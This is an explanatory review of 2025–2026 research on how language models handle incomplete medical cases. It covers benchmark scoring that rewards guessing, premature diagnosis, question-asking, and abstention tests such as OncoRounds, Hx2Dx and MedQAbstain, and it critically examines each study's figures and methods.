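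Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions so that a model can adjust to it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, already subtracts a point for each wrong answer. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score once wrong answers counted against a model.

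The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on training is inferred. Much reasoning training uses right-or-wrong marks as the reward, which directly pushes a model toward answering. A public test affects a model only if developers choose their data and methods to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but they did not train a model under each marking scheme to measure the difference.

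The last row of the table matches the headache example from the previous section, in which an assistant should reassure a patient only when it is more than 99.5% sure that the cause is harmless. A test with a penalty of 1 would reward reassuring the patient at 51% confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider such a penalty impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the product and its users.

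Penalties would also do little to encourage questions. When a test ends after one reply, a question goes unanswered and scores the same as giving up, so a model trained with high penalties might learn to say that it cannot tell. If the test provided an answer to the question and marked the final reply, asking could score higher than guessing even without a penalty. For example, a model that was right 60% of the time on the first message and 90% after one question would average 0.9 by asking and 0.6 by guessing.

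### What happened to GPT-4's calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a finding often cited in accounts of overconfident models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's chart and explain that the pretraining loss pushes a model toward calibration, while later training uses other objectives that need not preserve it.

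The finding covers only GPT-4, a model now more than three years old. It concerns the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the letters A to D, not the confidence it expressed in words, and the questions included all the information needed to answer them.

Later results are more mixed. Tülu became more likely to abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question during preference training, and Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that further training can improve how models express uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer on 51% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The Tülu experiment and this comparison show that training after the first stage can make a model more willing to hold back as well as less, though neither measured calibration.

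### Other explanations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides evidence against the idea that models' habit of answering instead of asking is partly a product of the tests. The concern is that an exam question practically requires an answer, so a model's replies to one could be a poor guide to its behavior in conversation. Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarizing into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how fast Jay made snowballs and how fast they melted.

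The average score of 15 models fell from 90% when they received the complete instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces over several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. On four of the six tasks, the models usually attempted a full answer to the first message. They then relied too heavily on that attempt as new information arrived, much like clinicians who settle on a diagnosis too early (premature closure).

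On the other two tasks, coding and mathematics, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, against 64.4 when they did so in the last fifth. All 15 models showed a difference in this direction. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not make any model wait, and the problems that drew early answers may have differed from the rest. The simulated user also kept supplying details whether or not the model asked for them, but a patient who has received what looks like a full answer may not write again.

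Product design is another possible cause. Companies control the length and confidence of a chatbot's replies partly through a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. But instructions are not the whole cause, because the models in the snowball experiment still answered early when the researchers gave them only minimal instructions.

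A preference for long replies could also contribute to models answering instead of asking. Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, and that the reasoning models they tested wrote replies about 33% longer than the other models did. If a company tells its judges to favor thorough replies, that instruction becomes part of preference training, which makes the effect of reply length hard to separate from the effect of preference training.

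Users may simply want an answer. If so, judges who prefer complete replies reflect what people want, and a model that asked more questions would be a worse product. Earlier research summarized by Laban and Hayashi gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that humans were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions or seek clarification. People evidently accept many more questions from one another than they get from chatbots. But that research does not establish what a worried patient wants, and patients may judge a question differently once they know the outcome. The woman with stomach pain might find a question about her period irritating, then be very glad of it after a positive pregnancy test. Zhang and colleagues proposed letting people judge the completed exchange, but their experiments used simulated users, so what real users would prefer remains open.

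Limited ability also seems to play a part, although none of the explanations above depends on it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems in medicine and other fields with one or more facts missing. The models recognized that they needed more information but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them how many facts were missing only slightly improved their choice of which ones to request. They solved the same logic problems correctly when given the missing facts. Changing the rewards might therefore make a model ask more often without making it ask for the right things, or for enough of them.

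### How much current models differ

Current language models differ in how readily they answer when they lack the necessary knowledge, which suggests that answering too readily is not unavoidable. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that received a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an admission of ignorance. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but on an earlier version of the test.

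A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high rate. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5 had the second-highest share of correct answers but a rate more than three times that of the best model. A model that answered 65 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 51% would answer about 18 of the remaining 35 wrongly and decline or partly answer the other 17. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including mistakes the model made with high confidence. The firm ran GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting and the Gemini models at high effort, which may account for some of the gap between them.

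Google's models have changed greatly in a year. In the same November 2025 results, the best model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a rate of 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was also more than three times as high. The test has since dropped its easiest questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this change is unlikely to explain a fall from above 80% to 4%. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, since Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings). A difference in training is the most plausible explanation, although the rates do not show which part of training is responsible.

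These rates cover gaps in a model's knowledge, not missing facts about a patient. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts could still assume that the woman with stomach pain is not pregnant. The physicians' comparison that OpenAI published in June 2026 is closer to her situation. In it, GPT-5.5 Instant was better than older models at seeking needed context, which suggests that this habit can also change from one model to the next.

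## How do models perform before all the findings are in?

Researchers test models on unfinished cases in two main ways. They either release the findings in stages and question the model at each stage, or make the model request the findings itself, as a chatbot would have to when a woman reports stomach pain. A large study of each kind came out in 2026. Both found that models were weakest at the differential diagnosis, although news reports exaggerated this weakness.

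### Twenty-one models on staged vignettes

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) reports the Mass General Brigham study, which tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. The researchers supply each case one part at a time, so the model never has to ask for information. It answers questions on the differential diagnosis, then on which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

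Most of the questions are multiple choice, with instructions to select all that apply. The researchers ran every vignette three times on each model, which produced 16,254 responses. Nine medical students marked the responses against the manual's answer key, with one student marking each response.

The models failed differential diagnosis questions most often, frequently more than 80% of the time. They did best on final diagnoses, where HealthDay reports failure rates below 40%. The hospital, Mass General Brigham, gave a more favorable figure in its own press release, saying that models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

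### What the 80% figure measures

A "failure" in this study is any question that a model did not answer perfectly. A model that picked five of six correct conditions failed, and so did one that picked all six and added a seventh.

This kind of marking produces high failure rates even when most of the individual choices are right. Suppose a question offers ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it fails about 80% of the questions. A final diagnosis is usually a single condition, so there are fewer chances for a small error to fail the question.

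Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy across all types of question, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the models. Their summary score shows that the models did much better than 20% on differential diagnosis too. The score plots a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by the largest possible area. If a model has accuracy d on one type and is perfect on the other four, its score is (3 + 2d) / 5. A model with 20% accuracy on differential questions could therefore score at most 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, so its accuracy on these questions must have been at least 45%. A physician's commentary at Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on them at about 75% when partly right answers earn partial credit.

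Headlines saying that chatbots are "wrong 80% of the time" mistakenly apply a result for one type of question to medical advice in general, and they mistakenly treat an imperfect list of possible diagnoses as a wrong answer. Euronews (2026) made only the second mistake when it reported that models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time". A list that omits one minor possibility may still be appropriate and lead to the right tests.

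### What still stands

The weakness in differential diagnosis does not depend on the all-or-nothing marking. Rao and colleagues modeled accuracy statistically and found it was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis questions than on final diagnosis questions. The gap appeared in nearly every language model they tested, including the newest.

It is less clear what kind of mistake the models were making. Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to premature closure, but their 80% failure rate does not distinguish lists that are too short from lists that are too long, and these errors need different corrections. *VeriDx* (2026), which also released cases in stages, found that models frequently made the differential too broad and then failed to narrow it when new evidence arrived. A clinician could miss an ectopic pregnancy because a model left it out, or lose time because the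 model listed it among 20 other conditions without indicating which to check first.

The study also can't show whether the models were worse than doctors, because no clinicians answered the same questions. Early questions are harder for anyone because less evidence is available, and a doctor required to produce a perfect list might also fail most of them.

In a Science study discussed by Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases at every stage measured, including initial triage, when little information was available. The model was not significantly better than the physicians at including diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Sivanathan and colleagues add that clinicians had written even the sparse triage notes, so someone had already decided which facts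 were worth recording. A patient typing into a chatbot has no nurse to pick out the important facts. Eight of the critique's 13 authors are affiliated with Atman Labs, a company, although the paper declares no conflict of interest. Their point about the notes holds regardless of that affiliation.

Another limitation is that the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are about a year old. The models were also tested with optional reasoning and web search switched off, so the results may understate what the same models could do in ordinary use.

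However, reasoning does not always help when a case is incomplete. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave models one finding at a time and let them either wait for the next or commit to a diagnosis. Turning on reasoning made all seven models they tested this way commit earlier. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B answered too soon in 94.1% of cases, up from 36.6%, and its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. These were open-weight models, and the result may not hold for the commercial models in Rao and colleagues' study.

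In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), Susana Manso García, a general practitioner, praised the study's design and the number of models it tested. Among its limits, she noted that students marked the answers and that the models may have been trained on the vignettes, which are public. Prior exposure would probably have raised the scores, so it cannot explain the poor results on differential diagnosis.

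### OncoRounds: models that must request the data

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) required models to request information themselves, which the staged vignettes do not. Their test, OncoRounds, was published in July. It gives a model a short description of a patient with a blood disease, usually cancer. On each turn, the model can either request one piece of information, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or stop and give its diagnosis, differential and treatment plan.

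Each of the 20 cases has three rounds, which follow the patient from an outpatient visit through the first week on a hospital ward to the planning of long-term treatment. Each round adds new kinds of data. A hematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training, and other specialists reviewed them.

The researchers tested 32 models. Each correct element of an answer earned one point, and each partly correct element earned half a point. A model's overall score was the average of its scores for diagnosis, differential and treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, with 40.2%. On average, models scored 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential. Every model scored lowest on the differential.

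This last result strengthens the finding from the staged vignettes, because the models did badly even though OncoRounds marks lists more leniently. If the answer key has five conditions, OncoRounds counts only a model's best five suggestions and doesn't penalize extra ones until there are more than ten. Braitsch and colleagues caution that experts disagree more about what makes a good differential than about a diagnosis, which makes this part of the scoring less reliable.

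The models also requested less as each case went on:

| | Outpatient visit | First week on the ward | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnoses fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnoses fully wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The fall in the last round matters because the genetic results arrive then, and treatment for these cancers often depends on them. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the fall may be partly due to the length of the conversation by that point. Several models made only one or two requests before giving an answer. But good doctors don't order every available test either, and the study has no figures for how much of the data a hematologist would have requested.

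The scoring may favor GPT-5 Mini, because five copies of it judged the answers by majority vote and it was also one of the 32 models tested. It ranked tenth overall but had the highest treatment score, 70.7%. The judges agreed well with a hematologist who scored a sample of the same answers, and were slightly stricter. That check does not rule out that they gave higher scores to answers written in GPT-5 Mini's style.

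### Do models anchor on their first diagnosis?

*Anchoring* means holding on to a first impression despite evidence against it. *Search satisficing* means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Both can lead to premature closure. Doctors are prone to both, and Braitsch and colleagues report that models are too.

The paper's main evidence for anchoring comes from 323 cases in which a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right. In 212 of them (65.6%), the diagnosis was still not fully correct in the last round. The standard for a correct answer also rose between rounds, which may partly explain this result.

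In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was enough for full marks in the first round, and 29 models got it right. By the last round the disease had turned into acute myeloid leukemia, and full marks required the leukemia's subtype, the chromosome changes behind it, its risk category and the fact that it had resisted treatment or returned. Of the 29 models, 26 lost their "correct" rating. Several of them had recognized the change to leukemia, so they had not anchored on their first diagnosis, but they lost marks for leaving out some of the detail. In another case, where the final answer was nearly the same as the first, all 30 models that were correct in the first round were still correct in the last.

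Across all the cases, models that began with a fully correct diagnosis ended with one 49% of the time, compared with 34% for those that began with a wrong or partly right one. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their counts give rates of 65.6% and 49.2%, a ratio of about 1.3. Models that began with a mistake were more likely to end with one. This 15-point difference could easily arise because some cases are harder and some models weaker, even if the first diagnosis had no influence on the final one.

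Models also differed greatly in how often they corrected initial diagnoses that were not fully right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of nine. These numbers are too small to rank the models reliably, but the differences are hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that the problem is built into how language models process incomplete information.

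The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 look for biases in 1,008 passages of written reasoning from the 17 models that showed their reasoning in full, including Opus 4.6 itself. It found errors in 89 passages and attached 93 labels, most often search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. The claim that these are the dominant errors is therefore based on fewer than one passage in ten. The labeling also excluded incomplete workups and missed findings, which the benchmark measured separately. For search satisficing, the drop in requests is stronger evidence than the labels, although it shows only that the models stopped, not why.

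Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the quality of the reasoning on a ten-point scale. Models with higher grades tended to score higher on accuracy, with a moderate correlation across the 17 models (R = 0.56), although the abstract says the grades "decorrelated from accuracy", which suggests no relationship. The data do support a warning against trusting an answer because its explanation looks good, since 91% of the passages met the threshold for high-quality reasoning while the average overall score was 56.3%.

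### Would requesting more data raise accuracy?

Among the 32 models, those that obtained a larger share of the available data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This correlation does not establish that a model would do better if it asked for more.

That does not follow, because a third factor could produce both results. A model that understands blood cancer better will request more useful tests and also interpret the results better. Newer models generally scored higher (R = 0.51 with release date), and they may have improved at both tasks for the same reason. A poorly targeted or premature request obtained nothing, so the share of data obtained also partly reflects how well a model chose its requests. Making a weak model ask twice as often might mostly produce more bad requests. GLM 4.7 made more requests per round than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (an average of 5.6 versus 4.3) but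 scored lower (50.3% versus 64.8%).

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) kept the model the same and varied the facts it received, using 181 cases that GPT-5.5 could diagnose from the full record. In one condition, GPT-5.5 had to request facts without knowing the results. In the other, it read the completed case with the diagnosis removed and selected the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone.

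GPT-5.5 was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests for information, compared with 73.5% when it had three facts chosen in hindsight. Part of the gap arose because the three requests yielded only about two new facts. A quarter of the requests repeated information it already had, and others matched nothing in the record. When Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, accuracy was still 63.0%. The number of facts therefore accounts for about 10 points of the gap, and the choice of facts for about 30.

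Ling recognizes that hindsight is an unfair standard, because someone who has read the whole record can pick the one scan that came back abnormal, and nobody could know beforehand which scan that would be. The 30 points are therefore an upper limit on the gain from asking better questions, and the true gain is probably smaller. The experiment still shows that the same model, given the same amount of information, can do far better or worse depending on which facts it has.

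Feng and colleagues tested the effect of making models wait for more findings before answering. For each of their 1,050 cases, three AI models had agreed on the point at which the findings ruled out every alternative diagnosis on a list of ten. When a model had answered before that point, the researchers made it wait until then. Accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. The models received the additional findings without asking for them, but a chatbot would have to ask for more information if the patient thought the conversation was over.

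*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that in psychiatric cases, too, models not instructed to hold back made most of their diagnoses before experts considered the information sufficient. A model's ability to recognize when it has enough information is separate from how much it gains from having that information.

### Results for late-2026 models

The most recent large test, Hx2Dx Arena, combines these approaches and includes a model from the GPT-6 family. In *Hx2Dx*, published in November, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The model playing the doctor starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what the model asks, and order examinations and tests, for up to 50 turns in total.

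Each model also diagnosed the same cases when given all the information at once. In another experiment, the researchers took the consultations by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful interviewer, removed its diagnoses and had the other models finish the cases. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were at least partly correct.

| Model | Whole case supplied | Gathered its own findings | Used GLM 5.3 Flash's consultation |
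|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

All seven models scored between 25 and 37 points lower when they had to gather the findings themselves than when they had the complete case. GPT-6 Luna was the best at interpreting a complete case but third-best at conducting a consultation. When it interpreted the consultations GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted, it did slightly better than GLM 5.3 Flash had, but the difference was not statistically significant.

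The last column is stronger evidence than the correlation in OncoRounds, because each model stayed the same and only the consultation changed. All six models improved, and the three weakest gained between 19 and 24 points. Some of that gain may have come from GLM 5.3 Flash's written readings of scans and other images, which were included in the consultations. A weak model could have copied an interpretation it would not have reached alone.

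Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others, and for most models they were slightly longer, perhaps because hard cases take more time. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Premature closure is a poor explanation for these failures, because the models kept investigating but did not find what they needed. Similarly, in MediQ, an earlier test of question-asking, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3% (cited in Sivanathan et al.).

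Sivanathan and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in gathering information, not in medical knowledge. The table largely supports this conclusion for GPT-6 Luna, but less so for the smaller models, since Gemma 3 27B missed 45% of the diagnoses even when given the whole case. Ling's experiment cannot settle the question because it used only cases that GPT-5.5 already had the knowledge to solve.

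The losses in the table are probably larger than those in everyday use. The journal publishes unusual cases that are useful for teaching, and the complete version of each includes every test result, sometimes one that nearly establishes the diagnosis by itself. Some of the reports are decades old, so models may also have recognized them from training more easily when they saw the whole text. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient and graded the diagnoses while also competing, but it finished fourth, so there is no sign that this helped it.

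The seven models are mostly small or inexpensive versions. Hx2Dx Arena has not tested the strongest models on sale in December 2026, which may lose less accuracy. It also scores only the diagnosis, not the advice the patient would receive. A model that mistook one cause of severe abdominal pain for another might still have sent the patient to hospital in time, and one with a partly correct diagnosis might have wrongly told her to wait.

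## Can models tell when they know too little to decide?

A model can know the relevant medicine and still misjudge whether it has enough information to decide. It needs to know how appendicitis and a twisted ovary present to tell them apart. But to judge whether the woman with stomach pain has said enough, it also has to work out whether anything she left out could change the advice.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can tell when it knows too little to decide, because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer. Huang and colleagues report that in MediQ, the earlier test of question-asking, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening description alone. Medical knowledge does not guarantee the skill. Huang and colleagues built their own medical problems from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. When they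 gave models the trees word for word, accuracy rose substantially, but the models still made mistakes.

### When more facts look like enough facts

In *When to Stop Asking*, published in October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues tested almost in isolation whether models can tell when they know too little to decide. Each question has two short cases, both with facts missing. Only one is determinable, meaning that no value of the missing facts would change the decision. The model has to pick that case, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

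The cases come from 15 clinical scores, including ones for appendicitis, pneumonia and stroke risk. The researchers made 120 basic pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair lack the same number of facts and are about equally long. They used each pair in nine versions, which gives 1,080 pairs.

One pair uses patients similar to those in the earlier CHADS2 example. The first is already certain to be at high risk of stroke, while the second, who has high blood pressure, could still fall on either side of the threshold. Another version adds that the second patient is 68. Age is a factor in the score, but a previous stroke would still raise the total from 1 to 3, so the case remains undeterminable.

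The table shows how often models picked the wrong case, in percent.

| Model and reasoning setting | Nothing added | Relevant fact added to the undeterminable case | Relevant fact added to the determinable case | Irrelevant text added to the undeterminable case | Irrelevant text added to the determinable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 34.2 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.5, maximum | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
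| Claude Opus 4.5, none | 42.5 | 52.5 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 12.5 | 23.3 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 14.2 |

Adding one relevant but insufficient fact to the indeterminable case made GPT-5.5 without reasoning slightly less accurate than chance. Adding the same kind of fact to the determinable case made it more accurate. Either way, the model favored the case with the added fact. Watanabe and colleagues call this *factor coverage bias*, the tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it.

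Adding a fact also makes a case longer, and models might prefer longer cases. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a note that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. Without reasoning, this pushed models away from the longer case. With reasoning, it had little effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Length therefore cannot explain why models favor a case with an added relevant fact.

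Reasoning reduced errors in all five models tested but did not reliably remove the bias. For Claude Opus 4.5 at high reasoning, a relevant fact in the wrong place nearly doubled the error rate. Lower settings were much less safe for this model. At low reasoning, the added fact raised its error rate from 22.5% to 41.7%. Three open-weight Qwen models showed the same bias with reasoning on. The result for GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning is less clear, because its error rate rose from 1.7% to 5%, or from two wrong answers to six, which could be chance.

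The prompt named each score but didn't list its items or threshold, so some mistakes may have come from misremembering the rules. That is unlikely to be GPT-5.5's main problem. It picked the wrong case a third of the time when it answered immediately, but it made almost no errors at maximum reasoning, so it must have learned nearly all the rules.

The question was which case could be decided, and the first patient's risk was already certain. A more charitable reading of the bias is that once the second patient's age is known, only the stroke history is missing, so a model may sensibly treat that case as closer to being settled. It may also be treating a past stroke as unlikely.

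### Decide, ask or defer

A model that finds the evidence insufficient still has to choose what to do next. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let models give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer by handing the case to a clinician. Many tests count both asking and deferring as abstention, although only asking continues the conversation.

Researchers took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, and showed the models each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, making 200 versions in total. They did this without telling the models how much was hidden. A model that chose to ask for more information saw a list of questions about the hidden facts, picked one and received the answer from the record. It then had to decide or defer.

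| First choice, share of the 200 states | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models disagreed in 137 of the 200 states. They disagreed slightly more often when they had all the evidence, in 37 of 50 cases. Qwen still asked for more evidence in half of the complete cases, though none was left to reveal. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of the complete cases, and equally often with only three-quarters of the evidence.

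The experiment does not show which models chose well, though they cannot all have done so. DDXPlus includes the correct diagnosis for each patient but does not indicate whether a model should have decided, asked or deferred. Qwen's requests for more information may have been reasonable, since in a separate run where it could only decide or abstain, it diagnosed 44 of the 50 complete cases and got nine of those wrong.

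Some of the disagreement may also come from the settings. Yang and Wu ran GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning off and left the other two models at their providers' defaults. This difference could matter a great deal, because reasoning strongly affected the results of the scoring test. The instructions also told every model that it was working on a synthetic benchmark rather than caring for a patient, which could have made the models less likely to defer.

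### The unsafe premature decision rate

Yang and Wu also propose a measure of deciding wrongly too soon, the *unsafe premature decision rate*:

unsafe premature decision rate = wrong diagnoses made on incomplete evidence / all states with incomplete evidence

The paper reports the rate of wrong diagnoses in incomplete states only for Qwen, in the run where the model had to decide or abstain. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 93 of the 150 incomplete states and was wrong in 23, or 15.3% of the 150. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 24%.

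The rate counts only wrong diagnoses, so an early guess that happens to be right isn't counted as unsafe. A model that never gives a diagnosis scores zero, the best possible result. The rate also treats any diagnosis made before the model has seen all the evidence as early, although a case can be settled long before the record is complete.

The rate also does not show that missing evidence caused the mistakes. Qwen was wrong in 24.7% of the diagnoses it gave on incomplete evidence and 20.5% of those it gave on complete evidence. The small gap suggests that many of the errors would have occurred even with complete evidence, though it may understate the effect of missing evidence if Qwen answered early mainly when the case was easy.

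### What asking achieved

Letting Qwen ask or defer, rather than only abstain, did not make it clearly safer. Across all 200 states, wrong diagnoses fell from 32 to 30, while correct ones fell from 105 to 78. With the extra options, Qwen deferred or reached the correct diagnosis in 14 of the 32 states where it had been wrong. But it gave wrong diagnoses in at least 12 other states, and it no longer gave the correct diagnosis in 43 states where it previously had.

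Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions. For each of the 105 times it asked for a fact that was available, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from the same hidden list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving the fact it chose and 57.1% of the time after receiving the random one. The difference was just statistically significant on one test and just short of significance on another, so Yang and Wu call it inconclusive.

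Accuracy improved even less. Of the diagnoses Qwen gave, 64.8% were right after its own questions and 66.7% after random ones. When the chosen and random facts differed, the chosen fact led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, with 49 ties. A question that makes a model readier to answer without making it more accurate could do harm, because the patient might think the inquiry was careful. But the sample is too small to rule out a real benefit, and each comparison used only one random fact.

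### Exam questions with something missing

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models would abstain on about 2,000 medical exam questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important clue from each question, then added an option to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never chose that option.

In one version of the test, GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the complete questions correctly. When the clue was removed and the model was allowed to abstain, it never abstained, and it answered 65% correctly and the rest wrongly. Evidently it could often find the right answer without the clue, perhaps because the answer options narrowed the possibilities, but it gave no sign of which answers had become unreliable.

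The prompt's wording probably contributed to this result. It included a statement that only one option was correct and an instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which could reasonably be taken as a request not to abstain. The OpenAI models are also old; the newest is from April 2025.

The researchers had people review a sample of answers by Qwen models. The reviewers judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on only five of those 38, a *recall* of 13%. They also abstained on two questions that a clinician could have answered, so five of their seven abstentions were justified, a *precision* of 71%.

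The counts do not support Machcha and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the precision, that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. Abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have had a precision of about 78%. The Qwen models abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and 18% of those that did not. Seven abstentions are too few to show that these models did worse than chance, but there is no sign that they could tell the two kinds of question apart.

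A harder version of the test leaves the patient's description intact but removes the correct answer from the options. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five leading models this way in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. The models still picked a wrong answer for 55–81% of questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, and 53–82% of those from AfriMed-QA, depending on the model. In open-ended tests, models answered inappropriately in 30% of 861 health questions on average, and in 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to induce mistakes.

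Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, also removed the correct answer from the options. Their test, MedQAbstain, presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, which gives models a clearer reason to abstain. The models still rarely did, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answer options.

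That last result is the most informative about incomplete cases, because a model given no question has no basis for a diagnosis. In the other questions with the correct answer removed, the patient's description may be complete, and the test is whether the model can detect that every option is wrong. Chatbot users do not normally supply a list of options, so these failure rates do not measure the share of real conversations that go wrong.

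Reasoning appears to make models better at recognizing when they have too little evidence, but no more willing to withhold an answer. In the scoring test, where models had to choose one case and could not abstain, reasoning made them much better at picking the determinable case. But in Machcha and colleagues' test, turning on Qwen's thinking mode slightly reduced abstention, and in the earlier study by Feng and colleagues, reasoning made models commit to a diagnosis sooner.

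### Knowing that something is missing

Models are often good at noticing that a problem lacks information. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing from logic problems, the models answered "none" in only 0.6% of cases on average. They had much more trouble identifying which facts were missing. When two facts were missing, no model identified exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems. When three were missing, no model did so in more than 20%.

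The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Mentioning the specific facts needed was associated with recovering from a bad first question, but remarking that information was missing had almost no association with recovery. A chatbot's statement that "I don't have enough information" is therefore little evidence that it knows what to ask.

A poor first question often did little harm, and whether models kept looking for the missing facts mattered more. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, models that asked an unhelpful first question but a useful second one did almost as well as those that started with a useful question.

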